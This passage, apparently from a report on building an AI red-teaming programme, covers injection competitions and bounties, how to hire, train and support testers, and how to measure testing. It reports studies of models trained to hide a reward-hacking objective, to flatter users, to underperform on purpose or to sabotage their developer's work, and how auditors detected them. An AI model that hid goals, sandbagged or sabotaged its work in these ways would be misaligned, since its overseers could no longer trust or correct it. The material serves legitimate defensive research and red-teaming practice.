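Gray Swan regularly holds public red-teaming competitions. It says the first, in September and October 2024, attracted 631 participants and paid $40,000 in prizes. A larger one followed in March and April 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists a prize pool of $171,800 from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with judges from the British and American government institutes. Gray Swan (2025) reported that entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with 62,000 successes.

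That is about ten cents per attempt and $2.77 per successful attack. In the late-2025 competition on indirect injection, the prizes came to about $4.60 per success. No contractor could match these prices, but these figures exclude the organiser's fees and the sponsors' staff time. Many of the successes also resemble one another, so the price of each distinct weakness is far higher.

The indirect injection competition has become a series. The Reflection Team lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Because the rounds are frequent, they can include the newest models and new scenarios.

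After the late-2025 round, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public. The British and American institutes received all the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published the test environments for everyone else, without most of the attacks but with 95 that had succeeded against an open model from Alibaba and against none of the closed models. They also offer to run the full set on request. The company with the email assistant could therefore benefit somewhat without sponsoring anything, by running its own attacker model in the public environments before trying it on the real assistant.

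The entrants earn much less than these totals suggest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Cameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, who took on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. People evidently enter for other reasons too, such as curiosity or reputation, so a sponsor can't assume that money alone will attract them to a dull target.

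Published crowd sizes are also a poor guide to how many people will attack any one system. Forbes says about 15,000 people use Gray Swan's platform, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims more than 23,000, but the late-2025 round had 464 participants.

These public events are less independent than they may appear. The largest AI developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, according to Forbes, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The company uses entrants' attacks to train Shade and a filter that it sells. Several of the sponsoring developers also helped design the late-2025 scenarios, and so helped decide what counted as an attack. A weakness outside those scenarios could not have appeared in the results. This is not evidence that anyone softened a result, and every model in that round proved vulnerable.

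In late 2026, Gray Swan moved from simulated scenarios to a bug bounty for injection attacks on production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring the three-week event. The Reflection Team calls it the largest and most realistic of its kind, and describes the prize only as large.

The change of target is an improvement whatever the prize. In the late-2025 competition, entrants could read the whole conversation before writing and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers seldom have this much information. But entrants could place text in only one spot and could not follow up. A working product has its own permissions and filters, so a successful attack on it is better evidence of what could happen to a customer.

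Bounties can still reward finding bypasses over fixing their cause. In Help Net Security's interview *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security discusses a series of flaws he reported in an Anthropic coding tool. Anthropic fixed and paid for each one, and each fix showed him where to look next. He considers the fixes competent and the payments fair, but objects that paying for each bypass makes the matter look closed while the design that allows the bypasses remains. A company running a bounty could reduce this problem by sending the second report on the same component to whoever designed it, and by paying extra for an explanation of the cause.

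Paying more for more harmful flaws also helps. The cloud company Vercel offered a total of $1 million over two weeks to anyone who could break out of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. ITPro reports that the top award of $50,000 was for a flaw that exposed or altered another customer's data. This gave entrants with limited time a good reason to look for the flaws that would hurt customers most.

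Some competitions don't test the sponsor's product. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces an online game with $100,000 in prizes, in which players attack agents in a fictional world. The game may be good practice and a useful way to meet candidates, but it won't find flaws in real products such as email assistants.

A bounty is probably a poor first step for the company with the email assistant, since somebody has to reproduce every report and an inexperienced team would soon fall behind. The company could begin by training its mail engineer for the application role and contracting a tester for two weeks before each major change. If the contractor keeps finding serious problems, the company has a good reason to make a permanent hire.

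### Judging candidates

Someone recruiting a tester will usually see four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

A competition record shows that the candidate can break prepared scenarios and is willing to persist, which matters because so few entrants produce most of the successes. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* tells participants that a verified record gets people hired. But the organisers choose the harm, the target and the place where the attacker can write, so a record is weak evidence of whether the candidate would pick the right harm for a payroll file or could explain the problem to a programmer. It may not show unaided skill either. One entrant told Gray Swan that he asked Claude to write a jailbreak of more than 4,000 words. A tester may well work this way on the job, so an interviewer should ask how the candidate directed the tool and checked its output.

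A published finding in a real product is stronger evidence of judgement, because nobody told the finder where to look. Meged's reports, for example, show that he could recognise one design problem behind several bugs. The interviewer should ask which part of the work the candidate did, since many findings have several authors. A lack of publications is much weaker evidence against a candidate, because contracts often forbid testers to write about what they found.

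A certificate shows that the holder covered a syllabus and passed an assessment on a certain date. According to an Infosecurity Magazine article, security certifications take 12 to 18 months to complete, by which time some of the content may be out of date. That is a bigger problem for content on attacks against models than for content on networks and permissions, which change more slowly.

A practical exercise lets the company watch every candidate do the same work on a system like its own. It is also the only one of the four that the company can design around the role. However, a few hours are a small sample of anyone's ability.

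Suppose the company with the email assistant invites applicants to a paid half-day exercise. Each receives a copy of the assistant loaded with invented mail, a diagram of the system, and the log of an automated test with the grader's verdicts. The company has planted three problems. One attack in the log failed on all five tries but works 10% of the time. The grader has recorded an ordinary reply as a leak. An outside contractor can read the folder where the assistant saves its drafts. The instructions name one server that candidates must not touch.

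Two people score each candidate separately before comparing notes. Here are the results for two invented applicants.

| What the assessors look for | Maximum | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms that matter to this company | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Finding working attacks | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Measuring how often they work | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Recognising the grader's mistake | 20 | 5 | 20 |
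| Writing a report that a programmer can act on | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 78 |
| Staying within the agreed scope | Required | Yes | Yes |

Candidate A found three ways to make the assistant misbehave, tried each once, and reported the grader's false leak as a fourth. Candidate B found one, repeated it 40 times, rejected the false leak and noticed the drafts folder. B is the better choice for the role of tester, because the attacker model can supply more attacks but can't determine which results are reliable. A company that counted only successful attacks would hire A. Even if the points for finding attacks were doubled, B would still rank higher, with 74% of the available points to A's 61%.

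Scope is a requirement and carries no points, so that no number of clever attacks can make up for touching the forbidden server.

The sheet also has to allow for luck. A candidate who repeats the unreliable attack ten times still has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time. The assessors should therefore give marks for deciding to repeat it and for explaining what ten failures do and don't rule out, whether or not the attack works. A member of staff should try the exercise beforehand, because a planted problem that nobody can find in half a day will make every applicant look weak.

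For the other roles, the company would keep the setting and change the task. An applicant for a tool-building role could repair the faulty grader and show how many errors remain. An applicant for application engineer could redesign the assistant's permissions so that it still handles the morning's mail. Candidate A might do better at one of these tasks than at testing, so the company would do well to ask before turning A away.

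## Training specialists and keeping them

Few applicants will do well on every line of that scoring sheet, so the company with the email assistant should expect to train whoever it hires. Most recruits will come from conventional security or machine learning and will tend to lack skills in the other field.

### Two routes into the work

Experienced penetration testers already know how to agree a scope, follow permissions from one system to the next and write up a finding. They have to learn how a model processes its input, why the same attack email may work on only one attempt in ten, and how graders go wrong. Those who are used to ruling out a flaw after three failed tries also have to test more times, or they will dismiss attacks that work.

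A machine learning engineer knows the statistics and can build an attacker model, but may never have read a permissions list or asked who owns a server before scanning it. The engineer needs to learn web security, threat modelling and the rules on authorised testing, and to stop thinking in averages. After years of improving a model's scores, an engineer may regard resisting 99% of attacks as excellent, even when an attacker can send thousands of emails.

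Commercial AI security courses suit recruits from security better than those from machine learning. OffSec, a security training company, aims its AI course at both groups but asks for solid security fundamentals and only basic familiarity with AI. CompTIA offers a broader certificate, *SecAI+*, and recommends three to four years in IT and at least two years of hands-on security work. A machine learning engineer would probably need some general security training first.

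Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who do red teaming may have little training in languages, culture, history or law. A company can't teach all of that, so recruits should at least learn when to call in a subject expert.

### Four stages of training

Both kinds of recruit could go through the same four stages, moving on when they have shown they can do what a stage requires rather than after a fixed time. No trial supports this sequence, but it follows the familiar principle of learning by doing. Han and E, in *Statement of Interest*, apply that principle to red teaming and argue that companies should design the work itself to give testers feedback, time for reflection and steadily harder tasks.

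Trainees start by reproducing known failures under supervision. The trainee takes an old finding, such as the email that got the assistant to copy a salary figure into a draft, and repeats the attack on a copy of the assistant as it was at the time. A specialist sits alongside and asks which part of the system let the attack through. Before starting, the trainee should work out how many runs are needed. If the attack works 10% of the time, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. To move on, the trainee must reproduce several findings from the written record alone, explain their causes, and spot an old report that was a grader's mistake.

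Trainees next practice on deliberately weak systems. Crucible's puzzles are free, and the public environments from the late-2025 injection competition are closer to real agents. The company should also build copies of its own assistant with planted flaws, some in the model's instructions and others in the permissions. One copy should have no planted flaws. Otherwise, trainees will learn to expect a flaw every time and may report weak evidence as a discovery. Trainees must find most of the planted flaws and describe them well enough for a programmer to reproduce them. For the clean copy, they must explain what they tried and how confident they are that it has no flaws.

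In paired testing, the trainee joins a specialist on a real test. They decide separately which scenarios matter and which reported successes are real, then compare answers. Overall agreement is a misleading measure. If 10 of 100 reported successes are real, a trainee who dismisses all 100 will still agree with a perfectly accurate specialist on 90. Better measures are how many of the ten the trainee caught and how many false reports the trainee accepted. The trainee is ready to move on when the remaining disagreements are ones that two experienced testers might also have.

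Finally, the trainee leads a test while the specialist watches and steps in only to prevent harm. The trainee must agree on the threat model and scope with the mail administrator, divide the work between people and tools, and tell managers what the test didn't cover. The specialist should also stage a surprise, such as a harmless but unexplained connection from the test machine to another of the company's servers. A trainee who notes the connection but continues the test isn't ready to lead. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they traced an alert to their own evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

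### What the certificates examine

Several companies launched AI security certificates in 2026. OffSec's *AI-300* course leads to one called OSAI, and Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announces a competing certificate, COAE. GIAC has added several that go with SANS courses. The SecOps Group had earlier released a practical exam on attacking language models. According to the blogger m8sec's *Certified AI/ML Pentester Review*, the company sells this exam without any teaching. These exams differ in how much they test practical skill rather than knowledge.

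| Certificate | Form of the exam | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI (OffSec) | 24-hour practical, then 24 hours to submit a report | Breaking into a simulated company through AI and conventional flaws |
| COAE (Hack The Box) | Seven-day practical | Assessing a simulated company's AI systems, including attacks on training data |
| C-AI/MLPen (The SecOps Group) | Practical | Attacking language models |
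| GAIPS (GIAC) | Includes hands-on tasks | Auditing and securing AI applications |
| GOAA (GIAC) | Two hours of multiple-choice and hands-on questions in the trial version | Using AI as an attacker's tool |
| GASAE (GIAC) | 82 questions in three hours, some hands-on | Using AI to automate security work |
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some hands-on | Broad knowledge of AI and security |

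OSAI candidates attack eight machines worth a total of 100 points. Going by the point values in OffSec's exam guide, five of these machines have an AI weakness and are together worth 75 points, which is also the pass mark. The other three are worth 25, so candidates must break at least four of the five AI machines to pass. Two further machines have no deliberate weakness and earn no points, so candidates also have to judge when to give up on a machine.

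OffSec lets candidates use any tool and warns that those who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely hard. This is realistic, but a pass doesn't show how much of the work the candidate could have done alone. An interviewer can ask about the candidate's written report, which must let a competent reader repeat every step. Hack The Box's candidates must also submit a commercial-quality report to pass, according to its *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

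CompTIA's exam is much closer to a test of recall. Candidates given all 60 questions average one minute on each, which leaves no time to measure an attack that works once in fifty tries. Securing AI systems accounts for 40% of the exam, using AI in security work for 24%, governance for 19% and basic concepts for 17%. The exam would suit a mail engineer or manager who needs the vocabulary.

An employer should check a certification's subject as well as its format. GASAE mainly covers automation, and the SANS Institute describes the course behind GOAA as preparation for attackers who use AI, although both certifications sound relevant to testing an email assistant. GAIPS better fits the role of application engineer.

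OffSec's exam guide, Hack The Box's announcement and CompTIA's exam page offer no evidence that certificate holders perform better at work. GIAC used a psychometric study to set the 70% pass mark for GASAE, but that kind of study doesn't test whether the exam predicts performance at work. Most of these certificates are also less than a year old, so there has been little time to follow their holders. A long practical exam resembles a tester's job more than a quiz does, which is a reason to prefer it but doesn't prove that it selects better testers. It also doesn't require candidates to find out from staff, such as those in payroll, which harms matter.

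A trainee's time probably costs more than the course fee. OffSec's course starts at $1,749 and contains 50 to 100 hours of material. At $60 an hour, those hours would cost another $3,000 to $6,000.

### Keeping knowledge current

A specialist's knowledge of attack wordings goes out of date quickly. Attacks that work on weak models seldom work on strong ones, so a tester who relied on an old collection could easily mistake an unsafe new model for a safe one. Knowledge of defences ages too, because a new filter or a differently trained model can fail in new ways. Permissions change more slowly, and it remains true that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

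Certificates are renewed and revised too slowly to keep up with changes in AI security. OffSec's OSAI never expires, and its OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder completes some continuing education. CompTIA expects to retire the first version of its exam after about three years. The field can change a lot in that time; DEF CON held its 2023 red-teaming challenge less than three years before OffSec launched its course in March 2026.

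A shared record of findings is useful from week to week. Each entry should include the model version, the attack, the number of attempts and successes, the likely cause and the fix. The record should also include failed ideas and false reports so the next tester doesn't waste time on them. When the supplier changes the model, a tool can replay every recorded attack overnight, and a trainee can investigate whatever behaves differently. The company should restrict access to the record, since an outsider could use the attacks in it.

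Rotating jobs spreads knowledge that people don't write down. The tester and the builder of automated tools could swap jobs for one test in four, so that the tester learns why the grader fails and the builder sees which attacks the tools never run. Swapping will slow the test down, so they shouldn't do it for the test before a major release. If the same person does both jobs, the mail engineer could work beside that person for a day during each test.

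Competitions give testers ideas from outside the company, which they otherwise get too rarely. The injection competition now runs often enough for a team to enter one round each quarter. The team should set aside the day after each round to try the best new ideas on its own assistant and add the results to the record.

### When tools do the beginners' work

Beginners can learn from routine jobs such as replaying old attacks, writing variations, sorting results and drafting reports. Tools can now do much of this work. If companies stop giving it to beginners, they may eventually run short of specialists to supervise the tools.

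Frederic Bull, security officer at Gremlin, says in Help Net Security's *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* that AI systems now match many entry-level analysts and engineers, and usually need only an experienced person to catch their confident mistakes. This makes it harder, he says, for newcomers to gain that experience. His team used AI to handle about nine times as many vulnerabilities as in the previous year with the same number of staff. This is one employer's account of general security work, and it doesn't show that Gremlin would otherwise have hired beginners. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine predicts that security teams will change from a pyramid to a diamond shape, which implies fewer junior jobs, but it gives no figures.

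People who do get hired may also learn less if AI does part of their work. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that we can't tell from existing measurements whether this is happening on a large scale. Records of AI use show which tasks people completed with help, but not whether they can now do them alone. Controlled studies measure independent skill more directly, but only in narrow groups, and their results vary with how people use the AI. Fan proposes linking usage records to separate skill assessments, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

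Many programmers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) said that AI tools helped them learn faster, but about 90 worried about relying on the tools too much, and similar numbers mentioned gaps in knowledge and poor problem-solving. These are impressions of tools from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how today's security testers learn.

A shortage of specialists would affect the tools too. A practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red teaming, said experts have to write the first examples when a tool is used in a field with no existing data. For example, a clinic that wants to automate tests of its AI assistant would first need someone who had learned to write them by hand.

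Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, say that companies could use automation to train beginners. They distinguish efficiency, which means more testing for less time and money, from proficiency, which means better testers. A tool designed for proficiency might introduce newcomers to harmful material gradually, or generate variations on an expert's attack. They also warn that relying too much on automation could take decisions away from testers and weaken their oversight.

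Zhang and colleagues draw their warning from content moderation, where staff review what users post. Social media platforms automated part of that work to cut costs and handle more posts. The researchers think this may have led to harsher treatment of moderators, who had to work faster without more support. But their article is a position essay and contains no data showing that beginners learn faster with the proposed tools.

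In April 2026, Qian and colleagues convened a workshop on the same tension at the CHI conference in Barcelona. Its proposed topics included libraries of test scenarios and methods for aligning automated work with human expertise. Both could help trainees, who could practice on the scenarios and compare their own judgments with an expert's. According to the workshop's site, HEARTS (2026), red-teamers could apply by answering short questions and didn't need to have written a research paper.

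Tools can give beginners more practice. A trainee who might try 20 attacks a day by hand can use a tool to run 2,000 and examine the results, and a tool can put new flaws in the practice assistant every morning. Trainees probably learn more when they do the thinking themselves. The company could have them write down what they expect before they see a tool's results, and give them hints before full answers. Trainees should also do some exercises in every stage without AI, so that the specialist can see what they can do alone.

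Automation also creates work that suits beginners. A trainee could judge the 67 reports from the earlier grading example before the specialist does, and would learn a lot about how graders fail. This exercise takes extra time, so a manager who counts only finished tests will be tempted to cut it.

### Strain, support and reasons to stay

Some tests of AI systems might disturb the specialists who run them. A specialist who works on several products may have to check both whether an email assistant leaks salaries, which is unlikely to disturb anyone, and whether a chatbot will produce threats or encourage suicide. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that testing for such output differs from content moderation because testers have to help create the material, often by playing the attacker. To check for racist output, for example, a tester may need to learn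 how white supremacists write and then imitate them.

Pendse and colleagues are particularly concerned about moral injury, meaning guilt or shame from taking part in something that violates one's own beliefs. Knowing that a model isn't a person may not fully protect testers. In one experiment that Pendse and colleagues cite, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, as many of the models that testers attack do.

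There is little direct evidence on red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming, and interviews with 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red teaming. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, and some felt worse about themselves the better they became at making a model misbehave.

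The survey doesn't show how common serious harm is among red-teamers. On average, people across the whole group rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with the material, while most of the group spent 30 to 40. People with more weekly exposure (a correlation of 0.36) and longer unbroken sessions (0.43) slept worse, but long hours in any job might have the same effect. When 14 workers later reviewed the findings, moral injury was among those they agreed with least. But the survey covered people still doing the work, so it probably missed some who had left because of it.

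Pendse and colleagues propose protections drawn from four other professions, including acting and social work. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and then talk with others about how the part felt. A tester could use a separate login and chat program for attacks, then close them and talk to colleagues. Managers of social workers can vary the cases they assign so that workers don't face the same kind of distress every day, and a red team's manager could vary projects for the same reason.

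War photographers treat disturbing images like radiation and limit their exposure. They also learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Content moderators shrink images or turn off the sound, and many find it easier to talk to colleagues than to a counsellor.

Pendse and colleagues did not test any of this on red-teamers, but they cite a study of moderators in which people who talked to colleagues had less distress, while those who used mental health services did not. The services may still help, since people in the most distress have the most reason to use them. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions weren't open to vendors' staff, so a company that hires contractors should check what support those workers get.

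Automation could ease the strain or add to it. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews was reassured by sending prompts from a prepared list, because somebody else had thought of them. But Pendse and colleagues warn that as tools take over familiar cases, people may be left with the most extreme ones. Managers should therefore track how long testers spend with disturbing material and how severe it is, not just how many attacks they write.

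Applicants should know what the work involves before they accept it. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, so the company should say in writing that testers can decline a topic without giving a reason. Support should be confidential and separate from the employer, because moderators have avoided counsellors for fear that their managers would hear what they said.

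Specialists leave over poor career prospects as well as strain. Some workers in the *AURA* study saw no career path, and one said the way to advance was to learn a new skill and then quit the role. Another expected to skip training events because they would cut into the hours their employer used to measure output. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting aside time for career development at least once a month.

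Pendse and colleagues also suggest telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. The company with the email assistant could do this by having the specialist who found a flaw help retest the fix. With a team of one or two, it can't offer many promotions, but it could make an experienced tester responsible for training the next recruit and pay them more for it.

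## Measuring the capability

Having paid for specialists, tools and training, the company with the email assistant will want to know whether they work. Every test produces a count of flaws, but that count can fall even if the assistant is no safer. If the tests found nine serious flaws last year and three this year, the assistant may have become safer, but it is also possible that the tester who found most of last year's flaws left, or that the attacker model refused half its runs without anyone noticing.

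### Three things that a count of findings mixes together

A system's security is how hard it is for the attackers in the threat model to do harm. The skill of a person or tool is the share of existing flaws they find and how rarely they report flaws that don't exist. The whole programme performs well if the company finds the flaws that matter, fixes them and keeps them fixed. A programme with excellent testers can still perform badly if nobody acts on their reports.

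The number of findings equals the number of flaws multiplied by the share the testers find. Three findings could be three quarters of four flaws or a tenth of thirty. To compare two versions of the assistant, the company has to use the same testers, tools and budget on both. To compare testers, it has to give them the same system, preferably one with known flaws. To judge the programme, it has to track each finding from the report to the fix.

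The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks shows how a weak tester can make any system look strong. On GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues' fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a company that relied on it would have given even the undefended model a perfect score. Their search program succeeded in 47–81% of scenarios on the same model.

A high success rate can also mislead. In one scenario of the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter protected it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A more likely explanation is that the contest rewarded short attacks, which gave entrants a reason to resubmit ones that already worked.

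Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where nobody would prefer a new treatment because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. People who compare attacks often make this kind of mistake, for instance by giving one attack more tries than another. A larger sample makes the comparison more precise but doesn't correct the mistake.

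The injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is better evidence for how the models rank than for any one model's attack success rate. Most models faced 130–160 different attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. But entrants chose where to spend their effort and knew more than a real attacker would, so Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as measures of security in actual use.

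### Seven measures and how people can game them

Seven measures are practical for a small team. Each can mislead even when everyone is honest, and if a bonus depends on one, somebody will probably find a way to improve the number without improving the work.

The number of **serious findings confirmed** should include only flaws that someone other than the finder has reproduced and that the person responsible for severity ratings has rated high or critical. Testers can inflate this number by exaggerating severity or by splitting one flaw into several. In the university network test, Lin and colleagues gave 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational, so a tester who reported one critical flaw as two high ones would gain two points. Counting causes instead of symptoms prevents such splitting, because two reported flaws that one code change would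 fix count as a single finding.

The company also has to decide whether to score the flaw or the tester. Lin and colleagues wanted to measure skill, so they added points for technical difficulty. If they had scored severity alone, the overall winner would have come fourth, and the professional who came fourth would have won. A critical flaw that anyone can exploit is a greater risk to a system's owner than an equally harmful one that takes an expert to exploit, so difficulty points belong in an assessment of the tester, not in a report on the system.

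Counting **findings nobody else made** measures what a tester adds to the group. The ten professionals in the university test found 49 distinct flaws between them. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. This measure depends on who else was looking, so a mediocre tester can score well in a weak team. It also rewards people for keeping a promising lead from their colleagues. The company can limit both problems by counting only serious flaws and crediting everyone who contributed.

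**Expert hours to the first success** measure how much skilled work an attacker needs to break a scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps a similar record. If the same specialist needs 11 hours this year for a scenario that took 6 last year, the assistant has probably improved. But a manager can produce the same rise by sending a weaker tester or withholding the documentation. Leaving out failed attempts makes the figure too low. If a specialist breaks three scenarios after 2, 3 and 4 hours and gives up on four others after 20 hours each, the average for the successes is 3 hours, but the median for all seven scenarios is more than 20.

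To measure the **share of the threat model covered**, the company can list every place where an attacker could write and every harm it fears. Six places and five harms make 30 combinations, so testing 24 of them gives 80% coverage. Coverage can reach 100% if testers make one cursory attempt at each combination or managers delete the difficult ones, so the company should set a minimum effort for each combination and keep a dated copy of the list.

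**False reports** are reports of flaws that nobody can confirm, including those caused by an automated grader's mistakes. A tester can eliminate them by reporting only what is certain, but would then leave out a flaw that appears once in fifty tries. The rate of false reports is therefore meaningful only alongside an estimate of how many real flaws the tester misses.

**Time to fix** is easy to misread because the usual median covers only the flaws that somebody fixed. Suppose a company fixes 8 of 20 flaws in a median of 5 days and leaves the other 12 open for more than 60. It can report a median of 5 days, though the median for all 20 is over 60. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites a real example. The security company Qualys found that the median time to close flaws that criminals were actively exploiting held steady at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. According to Verizon,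 the share of such flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. These figures concern patches for published software flaws, so they don't show how quickly organisations fix flaws in AI assistants.

Sistany proposes counting a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from the product, and listing measures that only limit the damage on a separate line. This rule is strict for AI systems, because no known fix completely prevents a model from following planted instructions. If the company moves the assistant's drafts out of the contractor's reach, it has fixed the drafts folder but only contained the injection. The rule is still worth using, because the company may otherwise forget that the injection works and give the assistant a new permission that makes it dangerous again.

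Sistany also points out that the share of findings fixed rises when a company searches less thoroughly, because it has fewer findings to fix. He recommends publishing the scope and settings of the search alongside that share. Unfixed findings are likely to be worse than average, because teams tend to fix the easy ones first and leave flaws in the basic design.

**Recurrence after a fix** is the share of fixed flaws that can be exploited again, in the same form or a slightly different one, within a set period such as six months. Programmers can make this share look low by retesting only the original wording or by recording each return as a new flaw. Chance also hides recurrences, because an attack that fails once in a retest may still work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed although nobody had fixed anything.

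### Tests with planted flaws

None of these measures shows how many flaws the testers overlooked. The company can find out by planting flaws in a copy of the assistant, as it does in training, and counting how many the testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same idea for ordinary software. Because the company knows which flaws it planted, the result reflects the testers' skill, not the system's security.

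Suppose the company plants 12 flaws and its team finds 9. The team's detection rate is 75%, although with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. If the team also found 30 unplanted flaws, and these are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about 30 / 0.75 = 40 unplanted flaws in total. It is hard to make planted flaws match unplanted ones in difficulty, because people tend to plant flaws they can easily imagine.

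In one of the best-known tests of this type, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

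The exercise showed that people can find a goal a model has learned to hide. Four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Success also depends on what auditors are allowed to inspect. In a separate exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

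Human exercises of this kind are also hard to repeat, because a team can't take part again once it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to an automated agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and examine the model's internal workings. It found the hidden objective in 13% of individual runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory.

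Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The pooling formula gives 43% for only four independent runs, so if the team combined more than four, the runs probably tended to fail together or the combining step discarded some right answers. Bricken and colleagues had also developed the agent on this exercise, which may have inflated its results. Even so, the human teams appear to have done better in 2025.

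AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many more planted problems. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, some harder to detect than others. They had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools.

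The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Another tool, designed to make the target more honest, lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the target began reporting faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

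These percentages aren't comparable with the human teams' three out of four, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. A security tester who filed reports that way would soon lose the programmers' trust.

AuditBench also shows how much a measurement of skill depends on the planted flaws. The best tool found 87% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models to audit. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A company that always plants the same kind of flaw will learn only how well its team finds that kind.

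Some tools could reveal useful evidence but didn't help the agent. The agent left one of these tools unused in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The company could likewise buy an excellent scanner and see no improvement because its staff don't use it, so it should measure its people and tools working together as well as separately.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five models at Anthropic. The team had trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and left the other two harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, along with scores and a summary report for each model. One researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

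The researcher classified all five correctly, while the automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when combining thousands of them. The researcher recovered that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A company testing an email assistant could easily make the same mistake by giving its managers only an average score.

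The test involved one person and five models, and random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries. The researcher normally does this job at Anthropic, so he was unusually well prepared. Treutlein and colleagues add that the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If they had behaved as well, the automated scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs without him.

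For the email assistant, someone outside the testing team should plant different kinds of flaws, such as an excessive permission, a business rule that the software doesn't enforce, or a weakness that takes two steps to exploit. Tools can repeat the test on a reset copy, but people need new flaws each time. Having testers also examine the clean copy from the training exercises shows how often they raise false alarms. Nobody should announce the test as a special event, because testers who know that flaws have been planted will search harder than usual.

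### Estimating what was missed

A company can also use a normal test to estimate how many flaws it missed, by comparing what two groups found independently. Ecologists use the same method to count animals they can't see all at once. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. *Vulnerability Forecasting* calls the software version the Lincoln index.

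Suppose tools find 40 flaws in the assistant and specialists find 25, including 10 that the tools also found. The specialists therefore found 25% of the 40 flaws that the tools found. If those 40 are typical of all the flaws, the specialists found about 25% of the total as well. Since they found 25 flaws, the total is about 100.

To put this in symbols, let N be the unknown total, a the number that the tools found, b the number that the specialists found, and m the number that both found. If the specialists are equally likely to find any flaw, then

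m / a = b / N

and therefore

N = a × b / m = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The company knows of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 distinct flaws, so about 45 remain. It can get the same answer from the 30 flaws that only the tools found and the 15 that only the specialists found, since 30 × 15 / 10 = 45.

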